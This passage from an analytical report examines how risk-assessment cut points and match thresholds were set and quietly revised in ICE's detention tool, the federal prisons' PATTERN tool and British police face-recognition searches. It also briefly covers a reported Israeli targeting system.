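ICE was fairly open about wanting the tool to do more than assess risk, telling staff in an early document that it had developed the RCA "to better support ICE immigration enforcement priorities". Recent arrival may also be linked to flight risk, because people who arrived recently have usually had less time to form ties that they would lose by disappearing. But the tool already measured those ties directly, and ICE reduced or removed the credit for them in the same revision. If recent arrival were a proxy for weak ties, it would make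 little sense to give someone with a family, a lawyer and a fixed address a high score because of their arrival date. Evans and Koulish also cite court data showing that most newly arrived asylum seekers attend their hearings.

An administration is entitled to decide whom to deport first, and Johnson's memo did that openly. The weakness of the 2015 version of the tool is that it presented the result to supervisors as "high flight risk". Unless supervisors opened the details, they saw only the level on the review screen and might reasonably have thought it reflected the person's chance of running away.

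### What happened to decisions

Koulish and Evans report how many people fell into each pair of risk levels in each period, and what ICE finally decided. Applying the matrix for each period to those counts shows what the two scores would have recommended if no law had required detention:

| | 2012–2013 | January 2014 | February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix: release | 1.2% | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| Matrix: supervisor to determine | 27.4% | 31.3% | 31.6% |
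| Matrix: detain with bond | 71.4% | 32.2% | 0% |
| Matrix: detain without bond | 0% | 28.0% | 64.1% |
| Decided: release | 10.4% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Decided: detain with bond | 16.4% | 14.2% | 2.7% |
| Decided: detain without bond | 73.2% | 77.8% | 91.5% |

(The article's own totals for the two later periods are different. For example, it has the 2015 matrix recommending detention without bond in 66,478 cases rather than 102,441. One gets exactly 66,478 by swapping the public-safety and flight scales, so this looks like a slip.)

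Decisions differed from the matrix's recommendations mostly because the law required detention for so many people, not because supervisors ignored the tool. The trend in the recommendations is more informative. In 2013 the matrix could not recommend detention without bond. By 2015 it did so for almost two-thirds of people, which brought it much closer to what ICE was already doing.

After the tool stopped recommending bond in February 2015, the bond rate fell from 14% to under 3%, even though supervisors could still set one. Part of the drop occurred because ICE was by then handling fewer people in ordinary court proceedings, the group eligible for bond. But the size of the drop suggests that supervisors seldom chose an option the tool no longer recommended.

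The label on the typical case also changed. The share of people who scored high on public safety rose from 22% in the first period to 42% in the second and 52% in the third. The lower cut point must explain part of the first increase but not the second, because the cut points stayed the same between the second and third periods. The second increase likely came from the new 7-point offences, the extra points for suspected gang affiliation, and ICE arresting more people with criminal records.

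A recommendation of "Supervisor to determine" did not reliably lead to release. The share of cases that the tool left to supervisors stayed at about 22% in all three periods, although the people in the group changed. The clearest evidence on how supervisors used this discretion comes from people with special vulnerabilities. ICE had told the United Nations refugee agency that it would not detain them unless a statute required it, and the tool mostly either recommended release or left the decision open. Koulish and Evans count 21,674 such people who were not subject to mandatory detention on the grounds in their charging papers, and ICE detained 12,321 of them, or 57%. Some of these people will have been in fast-track procedures that also require detention, so the detention rate where ICE had a choice was probably lower, but it was still far from what ICE had promised.

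### June 2017: the end of the release recommendation

After February 2015, release was the only lenient recommendation left, and only people rated low on both scales could get it. In early 2017 the Trump administration told ICE to enforce the law against everyone, regardless of risk. According to Koulish and Evans, the rate at which supervisors overrode the tool's recommendations for people with low public-safety risk rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May. In June ICE removed the release recommendation, and the override rate fell sharply.

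Koulish and Evans see the 2017 removal of the release recommendation as supervisors training the algorithm, as in 2014. The timing fits, but the case is weaker than for 2014, when ICE wrote down that it wanted fewer overrides. In 2017 the supervisors wanted the same thing as the administration, which might have removed the recommendation even if nobody had overridden it. Koulish and Evans also read the fall in overrides as a sign that officers agreed with the new version. But some of the fall was automatic, because detaining someone can't count as an override when the tool can never recommend release.

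Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that releases fell by about half when the tool changed, from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%. Because the change was sudden, people who came into custody shortly before and shortly after it should have been similar, so the drop is probably due to the tool. Deleting the recommendation would have had little effect if supervisors had been ignoring it and already detaining almost everyone they wanted to.

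So the recommendation had been protecting some people from detention, even under an administration that wanted them detained. Albright found the reverse in Kentucky, where adding a recommendation of release made judges more lenient, and the two results support each other. Officials learned nothing new about the person in front of them in either case. One weakness of the comparison is that any order to detain more people issued at the same moment would produce the same jump. A general change of mood over the spring of 2017 would not, because it would appear as a gradual rise.

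Hausman also found that officers followed the tool's detention recommendations at only a slightly lower rate after it could no longer recommend release. When an officer did go against the tool and order release, supervisors were more likely than before to overrule the officer.

The other half of releases continued, so the tool did not fully automate detention. Staff could still release someone, and they did so in about one decision in twenty.

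### New York

ICE's New York City field office went further than the national averages suggest. The New York Civil Liberties Union obtained records of 19,891 of the office's cases from 2013 to mid-2019. Koulish and Evans used them to study people rated low on both scales, for whom every version of the tool before June 2017 recommended release. The office detained about 40% of them without bond in 2013 and about 35% in 2014. By 2018 it was detaining all of them.

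The number of detained people with low public-safety risk also rose, from 228 in 2016 to 1,035 in 2018. This is partly because ICE arrested more people with no criminal record, and total detentions in the New York data more than doubled over the same period. The 100% figure is harder to explain by the change in arrests. If ICE arrests more low-risk people, one would expect more of them to be released, unless the office had stopped deciding case by case.

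That is the conclusion of a separate report on the New York area, *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, which Evans and Koulish summarise in their guide. It argues that ICE broke a legal duty to consider each person individually. The RCA's supporters had hoped the tool would make such a policy difficult, because supervisors would have to write down a reason for detaining each low-risk person. Supervisors no longer had to do this once the tool stopped recommending release.

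### Errors that nobody outside could find

ICE puts a summary of each assessment in the person's file, but it doesn't give a copy to the person, their lawyer or the immigration judge who reviews the detention. A lawyer therefore could not argue that a client had the wrong score, or that the client would have been rated low risk a year earlier. New Jersey's defence lawyers, by contrast, could read the framework and complain about it.

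The RCA contained at least one plain mistake. Congress made people deportable for violating an order of protection, but did not include this among the grounds that require detention. Whoever programmed the RCA included it anyway, so anyone facing that charge got a recommendation of detention without bond, regardless of their scores, and paperwork that wrongly treated them as ineligible for a bond hearing. Evans and Koulish think this may have affected thousands of people. They found the mistake by comparing the spreadsheet with the statute, which anyone could have done in 2012 if ICE had published the spreadsheet.

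## US federal prisons: cut points redrawn while release depended on them

ICE changed its detention tool out of public view. The First Step Act of 2018 requires more openness for the federal prisons' risk tool: the Attorney General must review it every year, with advice from a committee of outside experts, and publish the results. Even so, the Bureau of Prisons tightened the tool's cut points in early 2020 without announcing it. Prisoners found out a few months later, when their chance of going home during the COVID-19 pandemic depended on which side of a cut point their scores fell.

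### What PATTERN decides

Consultants to the Department of Justice built the tool, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), from the records of about 223,000 people who left federal prison between 2009 and 2015. It gives each prisoner a general score, which predicts whether they will be rearrested or returned to federal custody within three years of release, and a violent score, which predicts rearrest for violence. Men and women have separate points tables. Each score falls into one of four levels (minimum, low, medium or high), and the prisoner's overall level is the higher of the two.

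Prisoners whose offences do not disqualify them earn ten days of time credits for every 30 days they take part in approved programmes. Those at minimum or low risk can earn 15. According to the Brennan Center's *What Is the First Step Act* (2020), prisoners can use the credits to move to a halfway house or home confinement only if their risk level is low enough. Minimum and low both qualify, so the important cut point is the one between low and medium.

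The Department of Justice's *First Step Act of 2018 Risk and Needs Assessment System*, published in July 2019, explains how the consultants chose the first cut points. They started from the base rate of reoffending among all released prisoners, 47%, and set the top of the low range at about half that, 24%. This seems to be an average for everyone at or below the cut point, because 32% of people in the low range alone reoffended. The consultants tested nearly a dozen sets of cut points. The department said it wanted to make as many people as possible eligible for early release while considering public safety, but it didn't say how many needless months in prison it would accept to prevent one crime.

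### Five sets of cut points for men

These are the ranges for men's general scores:

| Version | Minimum | Low | Medium | High | Scores that changed level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | 10 or less | 11 to 33 | 34 to 45 | 46 or more | n/a |
| 1.2, as published in June 2020 | 10 or less | 11 to 30 | 31 to 43 | 44 or more | 31–33 up to medium, 44–45 up to high* |
| 1.2, as corrected in January 2021 | 8 or less | 9 to 30 | 31 to 43 | 44 or more | 9–10 up to low |
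| 1.3, as proposed in December 2021 | 11 or less | 12 to 32 | 33 to 44 | 45 or more | 9–11 down to minimum, 31–32 down to low, 44 down to medium* |
| 1.3, in force from May 2022 | 5 or less | 6 to 39 | 40 to 54 | 55 or more | 6–11 up to low, 33–39 down to low, 45–54 down to medium |

In the rows with an asterisk, the department changed the points as well as the cut points, so the same man could get a different score. The January 2021 and May 2022 rows are straightforward comparisons, because the points for men's general scores stayed the same.

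A hypothetical 35-year-old man convicted of a nonviolent federal offence has eight criminal history points, a high school diploma and an untreated drug problem. He has completed three programmes and has no history of violence, escape or prison misconduct. Under version 1.2, he gets 21 points for his age and 24 for his criminal history, minus 4 for the programmes and 4 for the diploma, which makes 37. Version 1.3 takes off 6 for the programmes and 2 for the diploma, so he still scores 37. He would have been classified as medium risk until May 2022 and as low risk since then, because the cut point changed.

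### Home confinement in 2020

On March 26, 2020, Attorney General William Barr told the Bureau to move suitable prisoners to home confinement to protect them from the virus, and he sent a second memo in early April. The memos gave priority to people who posed minimal risk to the public. The Sentencing Project's *Letter on Examining Best Practices for Incarceration and Detention During COVID-19* lists conditions including a PATTERN level of minimum, half of the sentence served and placement in a low- or minimum-security prison. The difference between minimum and low risk, which had not mattered for time credits, now affected who qualified for home confinement.

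That May, the news organisation ProPublica reported on Blayne Davis, a 38-year-old man serving a sentence for fraud at a prison camp in Louisiana. Davis had a violent score of 7. In the chart published in July 2019, the minimum-risk range for men went up to 21, so he expected to go home. Staff told him that he was low risk rather than minimum risk, and eventually gave him a different chart, printed from the Bureau's internal website, on which the minimum range ended at 6. This chart had typing errors and no letterhead, and came from a 20-page draft policy that the Bureau had never published.

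The draft was apparently never finalised, but the Bureau did adopt its cut points. Justin Long, a Bureau spokesman, told ProPublica that the draft "was not authorized for release" but confirmed that the Bureau had revised the risk categories without telling the public. He said that the 2019 report was interim, that the department had always planned to update the tool after feedback, and that a January 2020 update reflected the changes. That update, the Department of Justice's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2020), describes changes to the risk factors, but ProPublica found no mention in it of stricter categories.

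The Department of Justice published the new general ranges in June 2020, in its *First Step Act Implementation Fiscal Year 2020 90-Day Report*. The violent cut point of 6 also appears in the version 1.2 ranges that the department published in January 2021, so the draft was probably the manual for that version.

### How much the cut points tightened

ProPublica's comparison of 21 with 6 is not quite fair, because the department had also changed the points. Davis was scored in April 2020, when the Bureau was already using version 1.2, while the limit of 21 applied to the old points. Comparing the share of people at each level is better. The first and third rows below come from the July 2019 report. The other two come from the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) and cover people released a few years earlier.

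| Scale and version | Minimum | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, July 2019 | 20% | 28% | 17% | 35% |
| General, version 1.2 | 17% | 29% | 19% | 34% |
| Violent, July 2019 | 49% | 35% | 9% | 8% |
| Violent, version 1.2 | 20% | 42% | 14% | 24% |

The share of people at minimum risk hardly changed on the general scale but fell by more than half on the violent scale. Under the 2019 rules, 20% of people were at minimum risk on the general scale and 20% were at minimum risk overall, so the violent scale ruled out almost nobody who was at minimum risk on the general scale.

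Under version 1.2, the violent scale kept thousands of people out of the minimum risk level. The first annual review, the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), includes counts for everyone in custody on November 28, 2020. The general scale put 22,480 men at minimum risk, but only 18,530 were at minimum risk overall. The violent scale therefore raised the level of 3,950 men, or 3.2% of all men in custody, plus 119 women. The same calculation for the boundary between low and medium gives only 419 men. The stricter violent scale therefore had little effect on time credits but made a noticeable difference to anyone who needed to be at minimum risk.

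The figure of about 4,000 is only a rough estimate of how many people the change affected that spring, because a few of those counted would also have failed the old violent test and many would not have met Barr's other conditions. The department never published its own count. According to the Brennan Center, a department report released a week after ProPublica's story suggested that the effect was fairly small, but gave little data.

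Other obstacles seem to have kept more people in prison than the cut points did. By May 21, the Bureau had moved about 3,050 people to home confinement, or 1.8% of those under its supervision, although roughly 20% would have been at minimum risk under the 2019 rules. Sentencing Resource Counsel's *The Worsening COVID-19 Crisis in Federal Detention* (2020) recounts that the department's inspector general identified 957 people at the Lompoc prison complex in California who might qualify even under Barr's restrictive guidance, but the Bureau had moved only eight by the time of the study. A federal judge accused officials at the Elkton prison in Ohio of "thumbing their noses" at Barr's order and told them to consider low-risk prisoners too. The department asked the Supreme Court to halt the judge's order.

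Brandon Garrett, a law professor who studies risk tools, told ProPublica that it "tanks the whole enterprise" if officials can alter a tool strategically to keep low-risk people in prison. Garrett is right that changing the cut points effectively changes the tool. But there is little evidence that the Bureau changed them to limit releases during the pandemic. It began scoring prisoners with version 1.2 in late January 2020, two months before Barr's first memo, and it probably had the new ranges by then. A better criticism is that the Bureau still didn't publish the ranges after the memos had made minimum status so valuable, so prisoners and their lawyers were working from the wrong chart.

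### Errors in the points and the data

In August 2020, the National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency, hired two outside consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, for the first annual review. They found four mistakes in the published scoring rules:

- Men got up to 6 points on the violent scale for recent serious misconduct in prison, instead of up to 3.
- Women got up to 3 points on the general scale for the same thing, instead of up to 6.
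- Women got up to 20 points on the violent scale for criminal history, instead of up to 10.
- The minimum range for men's general scores ended at 10, instead of 8.

The first and third mistakes had made it harder to reach a lower risk level, while the second and fourth had made it easier. As a result, men with a general score of 9 or 10 had been mistakenly classified as minimum risk during the months when that classification mattered most. The Bureau promised that nobody would suffer from the errors and that it would reassess the 1,745 people whose level was affected.

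The consultants also found errors in the data used to set the points. The original developers had counted everyone who started a programme as having completed it, and each day of work in the prison industries as a separate work programme. They had also used people's age at release, although the Bureau scores people on their age at assessment. After Hester and Labrecque corrected the data and reran the models, the weights changed for 37 of 60 items, and 14,170 of the 130,669 people in custody would have had a different risk level. About 2,900 people rated medium risk would have been low risk with the corrected weights, and about 2,600 rated low risk would have been medium risk.

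The first version of the review, released on January 20, 2021, committed the Bureau to reassessing all 14,170 people. The department then revised the text and cut the number to 1,745, saying that the Attorney General had not yet approved the new weights. The 2,900 people therefore had to wait for version 1.3, which was formally adopted in April 2022. The department argued that the errors had not affected anyone's time credits because the pandemic had shut down most programmes.

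Staff also made mistakes filling in the forms. The Bureau's researchers compared the levels that staff had worked out by hand with those from a computer program, and more than 20% did not match, about twice as many people as the faulty weights affected. Staff had recorded only the final level and not the score, so the researchers had to ask regional offices for paper files to find out why the levels differed. The Bureau automated the scoring in August 2021.

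### The changes of 2022

Version 1.3 was meant to be as strict as version 1.2, so Hester and Labrecque chose cut points that reproduced, as closely as possible, the share of people at each risk level and how often they reoffended. They also noticed that between the first two versions, the developers had changed the multiples of the base rate that defined each level, while the shares stayed about the same. They concluded that the shares had determined the multiples. The developers seem to have decided how many people should be at low risk and then defined low risk to fit. This is true of the general scale, but on the violent scale the shares changed a great deal.

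The Attorney General then moved the general cut points before version 1.3 came into use, citing racial disparities. In the 2019 data, only 27% of Black men were classified as minimum or low risk, compared with 57% of white men. The department estimated that the new cut points would raise the number of Black men at those levels by 36% and the number of Hispanic men by 26%, according to NPR's *Justice Department works to curb racial bias in deciding who's released*, and expected smaller increases for Black and Hispanic women. It left the violent scale unchanged as a check for public safety.

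The cut points that took effect on May 7, 2022 were the clearest step towards easier release in PATTERN's history. Under the December 2021 proposal, 43% of the men released in the 2017 fiscal year would have been at minimum or low risk on the general scale. Under the May 2022 cut points, 52% of the men released in the 2019 fiscal year would have been. The two groups had similar average scores, so most of the difference must come from the cut points. The change also lowered the top of the minimum range from 11 to 5, so it was not more lenient for everyone. The share of men at minimum risk fell from 16% to 10%, which made no difference to time credits but would have mattered a lot under Barr's 2020 rules.

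The new cut points apply to everybody, so they left the racial gaps in PATTERN's predictions unchanged. On the general scale, PATTERN overpredicts reoffending for several groups, meaning that they reoffend less often than white people with the same score. Hester and Labrecque put the gap at 6% to 7% for Black women and 2% to 3% for Black men in the most recent groups they studied. On some of the violent scales the error goes the other way, and Black men and women reoffend more often than their scores suggest. The new cut points help Black men because so many of them had scores just above the old limit, whether or not those scores were accurate.

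The department may have given up some public safety for better statistics on race. Just over half of the men in the old medium range reoffended within three years, so a large minority, perhaps nearly half, of those who moved down to low risk will probably do so too. But almost all of these men will leave prison eventually, and the credits only bring the date forward. The harm from wrongly rating a man low risk is therefore the extra crime that results from releasing him some months sooner, which is likely to be much less than three years' worth. The department did not publish an estimate of this harm, so we can't tell whether 39 is a better limit than 32.

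Factors besides the cut points also held up releases. Senators questioned Carvajal (2021), then the Bureau's director, about the expert committee's criticisms, including that only about 31% of eligible prisoners had taken part in programmes in 2020. In January 2022, the Bureau issued a retroactive rule that gave far more credit for each completed programme. According to the Brennan Center, more than 6,100 people had moved to supervised release and another 3,155 to halfway houses or home confinement by April 5, a month before the new cut points took effect.

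### What the reviewers found and what they missed

The act's safeguards worked best against technical mistakes. Hester and Labrecque had the data and the computer code, and within months they found errors that the developers had missed. An outsider could not have done this, because the department refuses to release the data. Its agreements with the states that supply arrest records forbid it.

The expert committee had its main influence earlier, in autumn 2019, when the developers spent more than 100 hours answering its questions. On its advice, the department dropped two factors that might disadvantage minorities: age at first arrest or conviction, and whether the person had surrendered voluntarily. The committee and the department accepted a resulting loss of about 1% in accuracy. The committee's scrutiny didn't uncover the coding errors or lead the department to publish the new cut points.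 A prisoner with a copy of the old chart, and then a journalist, brought those to light.

The first annual review appeared eight months after ProPublica's story, too late to help Davis. An earlier review might not have revealed the problem either, because the reviewers' main measure of accuracy is how well the scores rank people, which doesn't depend on cut points. For men's general scores, that measure was 0.80 in 2019 and 0.79 for version 1.2. Hester and Labrecque acknowledge this limitation and report how often people at each risk level reoffend, but a stricter cut point looks like an improvement on that measure. Among people classified as minimum risk on the violent scale, the violent reoffending rate was 4% in 2019 and 1% under version 1.2, mainly because the Bureau had moved so many people out of that category.

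The fourth review, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), again found that PATTERN predicts reoffending well and that the general scale still overpredicts it for Black, Hispanic and Asian people. The Bureau is working with the University of California, Berkeley, to measure reconvictions instead of rearrests, which might reduce the gaps. The reviewers follow people for three years, so the most recent group in that review left prison by September 2019, before the Bureau had scored anyone with PATTERN, and the reviewers calculated their scores afterwards from old records. The four reviews therefore contain no evidence on how people behaved after PATTERN helped them get out early, or on how the changes to the cut points affected crime.

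## British police face search: a higher threshold reversed within weeks

Face recognition software estimates how alike two faces are, whereas the US tools in the previous sections estimate how someone will behave. Police have to set a threshold for how alike the faces must be before anyone looks into the match. In September 2024, Britain's police chiefs learned that their national search system produced more false matches for some groups than for others, and they raised the threshold. A month later they lowered it again because forces complained about getting fewer leads.

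### How a search works

The Police National Database (PND) holds about 19 million photographs that police took of people they detained. An officer with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, uploads it as a "probe image". The software converts each face into a set of numbers and scores the probe's similarity to the stored photographs from 0 to 1. It then lists candidates, best match first. As the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) explains, two settings control the list: the maximum number of candidates and the minimum score a photograph needs to be included.

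A threshold allows a search to return an empty list. Without one, every search returns a full list, even if the suspect has never been arrested. A false alarm is a search that returns somebody when the right person isn't in the database, and a miss is a search that fails to find someone who is in it.

A trained operator compares the candidates with the probe by eye and passes any likely match to an investigating officer. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, buys the software. Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the ministry's *Summary* (2025).

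A false alarm here affects someone whose old custody photograph happens to look like the person in the probe image, and who may never learn that police considered them a suspect.

### What the laboratory found

The Home Office commissioned the tests in winter 2023 from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. The laboratory used pictures of 401 actors, extras and police cadets, and a reference database of about 180,000 images. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. The table shows how often the software found the right person, and how often it returned somebody when the right person was absent:

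| Threshold | Right person found | False match, everyone | White men | White women | Asian men | Asian women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 15.8% | 20.9% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
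| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 38.6% | 48.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

Age mattered too. At 0.80, the false-match rate was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

News reports said that the system produced false matches almost 100 times as often for Black women as for white women. That ratio is for a threshold of 0.80, and it is unreliable because the 0.1% rate for white women amounts to about one false match in roughly 800 searches. The ratio falls to 12 at a threshold of 0.75 and to 5 at 0.70, even though Black women are falsely matched much more often at those settings, so the rates are a better guide to the harm than the ratio between them.

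A very high threshold also produces unequal error rates. At 0.90, the software found 99% of the Asian men who were in the database but only 83% of the Black men.

Suppose police run 1,000 searches for people who are in the database and 1,000 for people who are not. At these rates, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 finds 55 more people and adds 2 false alarms, which is an easy choice. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.75 finds 5 more people and adds 104 false alarms, so under the cost rule it is worth doing only if a miss is at least 21 times as bad as a false alarm. If all the searches were for Black women, the second change would find about one more person and add 286 false alarms.

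Real searches are harder than the laboratory's tests. The PND is about 100 times larger than the test database, so it contains more people who happen to look like the suspect. The test pictures were mostly sharp and well posed, but CCTV images are often blurred and badly posed, and even the right person may get a low score on a blurred picture. The laboratory warns that police may need to tune the threshold to the quality of their images.

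### Up in September, down in October

Most of what the public knows about the reversal comes from police documents seen by Liberty Investigates and the *Guardian*. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which represents the heads of the forces, learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024. It ordered the threshold raised to a level that greatly reduced the bias.

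The higher threshold cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is 3,500 searches with a result instead of 14,000. Forces complained that they had lost "investigative leads" and that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit. The NPCC restored the old threshold the following month. It acknowledges in its documents that the higher one had significantly reduced the impact of bias by race, age and sex.

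New Jersey's prosecutors had to ask the courts for a stricter rule and got only part of what they wanted, whereas the British forces took their complaint to the NPCC, a council of their own chiefs. According to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics*, ministers first heard about the bias that October. The NPCC lowered the threshold again the same month. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found out a year later. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called it "disappointing" that nobody had told it earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

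The Home Office and NPCC have refused to disclose the current threshold, but it is probably about 0.80 or lower, judging by the published results. The Home Office reports that, at the threshold police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches and some groups are more likely to appear wrongly in the results. In the laboratory's table, the software exceeds 99% only at about 0.80 or below. At 0.85 it finds the right person in 97.4% of searches, and the differences in false matches between groups are not statistically significant. At thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, at least one in ten searches for a Black woman who isn't in the database would return somebody else.

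### How many useful leads did forces lose?

The fall from 56% to 14% is in the share of searches that returned any candidate, right or wrong, so it doesn't show that forces lost three-quarters of their leads. Scottish figures suggest that most candidates are of no use. Police Scotland ran 3,813 searches of the PND in 2023–24, before the threshold changed, and got 57 positive matches or leads, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner. If 56% of those searches returned a candidate, about 2,100 did, and 97% of them produced no match or lead. At the higher threshold, around 530 would have returned a candidate, and those could have included all 57.

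That doesn't prove that the 57 would have passed the higher threshold. If they came from poor CCTV images, some may have scored low enough to be removed along with the false matches. Scotland's searches may also differ from those elsewhere, and its count may miss some successes.

Forces could have tested the complaint about lost leads by counting how many known suspects from old cases the higher threshold would have missed. Wilding and Boffey report no such count from the documents. Without one, the complaint shows only that officers were getting fewer results, which is the intended effect of a higher threshold.

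### The defence: officers check every match

DESIblitz reports that the NPCC's lead for the database told reporters the decision to restore the lower threshold was "not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public from people who could cause harm. The government's factsheet, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), lists real cases of this kind: 127 suspects whom police identified by face search after the riots of August 2024, and a man who admitted burgling 79 properties.

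Police also argue that a false match does little damage by itself, because they treat results as intelligence rather than evidence. An operator and an investigator both have to look at a candidate, and they must find other evidence before they act. If these checks work, most false alarms take a few minutes of an operator's time, while a miss could leave a rapist free. A low threshold would then be reasonable under the cost rule, just as a doctor may use an oversensitive first test if a reliable second one follows.

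The argument depends on the second test, the officers' check. Their comparisons are unusually difficult because the software has picked these faces out of 19 million for their resemblance to the suspect. Checking also doesn't remove the bias. If officers wrongly accept the same fraction of false matches for every group, the groups with more false matches will still have more innocent people under investigation.

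Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". He added that false matches also waste police time. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, acknowledged the new precautions but said it seemed clear that police had been using the tool without adequate safeguards.

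As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from PND searches, although nobody knew how many people they had questioned by mistake. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, later reported that retrospective face recognition was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

The best evidence on the checks is a November 2026 report by the police inspectorate for England and Wales, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Inspectors found that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence, and some made too few further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found that some users uploaded blurred images or pictures with several faces. The campaign group Big Brother Watch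 objected that police don't log their use of the tool, so someone could become a suspect without finding out why.

These findings don't show how often the checks fail, and "a small number of cases" could be very small relative to 300,000 searches a year. But the NPCC had justified the lower threshold by citing its confidence in the checks, and inspectors found officers who didn't know the most basic rule.

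The inspectorate had itself added to the demand. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025) reported that in 2025 it urged forces to "fully exploit" face search and to run a search before closing any investigation with a suitable image. Even if the threshold and error rate stay the same, more searches mean more false matches.

### Live recognition and the 0.6 threshold

Live face recognition instead scans everyone who passes a camera in a public place and compares them with a watchlist, a list of wanted or missing people that police draw up for the occasion. If a face scores above the threshold, officers nearby get an alert and decide whether to stop the person. The person at risk from a false alarm is therefore the passer-by. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, says police in London held him for 30 minutes after a false match while he proved who he was.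 He took the Metropolitan Police to court.

No statute sets the threshold. Each force chooses its own under national guidance from the College of Policing. POST reports that some of the systems use 0.6, which can't be compared with the PND's threshold because the PND uses different software with a different scale.

Forces use a threshold of about 0.6 largely because of tests the National Physical Laboratory (2023) carried out for the Metropolitan Police. The laboratory advised forces to stay at 0.6 or above where they could, because false alerts disproportionately affected Black people at lower settings. At the settings police use, the software had an 89% chance of spotting someone on the watchlist. With 10,000 people on the list, the chance of a false alert was at worst 1 in 6,000 for each passer-by, and there were no statistically significant differences by age, sex or ethnicity.

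Results on the street look better. At the 0.6 threshold, the Metropolitan Police got 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 10 were false, and made 962 arrests. The figures can't show how many wanted people walked past unnoticed.

Police have accepted a threshold for live recognition that misses about one wanted person in nine, but they rejected a threshold for the PND that returned fewer candidates. One plausible reason is that false alerts in the street cause police more trouble than false matches in the PND. A false alert takes up officers' time and angers a member of the public, who sometimes involves a lawyer. A false match appears on an operator's screen, and the person in the photograph usually doesn't know about it.

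Live recognition is also easier to check from outside. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, which gives official figures from the port of Holyhead, lists the threshold, 0.64 each time, with the number of faces and alerts for each deployment. One three-day operation captured 2,038 faces and produced no alerts. Essex Police paused live deployments after finding possible accuracy and bias problems in its system, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that audits of five forces found weaker compliance with data protection rules in retrospective searches than in live use.

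### New software and a proposed law

In the long term, the government plans to address the bias by replacing the PND's software. The Home Office chose an algorithm from the company Idemia and had the laboratory test it. In December 2025 it expected operational tests in early 2026. By November 2026, the Home Office was promising in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that forces could start to use the new algorithm "from next year". Police will therefore have had the old one for more than two years after their chiefs learned of the bias.

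A better algorithm should make the choice easier, since it can return fewer false matches without losing as many true ones. But the Home Office claimed in 2025 that the new software "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation", and for false matches that is also true of the old software at 0.85. The NPCC tried a higher setting and gave it up within weeks. If the new software also returns fewer candidates than the forces want at its fair setting, they will have the same reason to lower the threshold.

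The law may change as well. A public consultation ran from December 4, 2025 to February 12, 2026, and in June digital rights groups sent the Home Office a joint letter on what they considered the minimum protections, as Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reported. The government replied on November 4. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises a statute covering face recognition and similar technologies and a single independent body to oversee them. That body could ask a court to stop a force from using a system, and police would have to use technology that had passed independent tests for bias.

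The announcement doesn't mention thresholds, though a bias test is valid only if it uses the threshold at which the software will run. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomes the plan but asks who will decide whether a particular use is effective and acceptable, and whether the new body will have enough money. The government had not yet put the bill before Parliament when the commissioner published the statement on November 17.

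### A reported case in the Israeli military

A similar but much more serious allegation concerns the Israeli military. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that the military used a system called Lavender to rate people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Officers told the magazine that there was no fixed rating at which someone became a target. One said that superiors kept pressing for more targets, and that on days when too few people had a high enough rating, officers attacked at a lower threshold.

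The report rests on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people its forces could attack. The British reversal is much better documented, since the NPCC's own papers record the complaints and the figures before and after. If the officers' account is accurate, the same kind of pressure existed in the Israeli case, but a false alarm there could kill the person wrongly identified and anyone nearby.

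## Online platforms and AI developers: pressure for fewer false alarms

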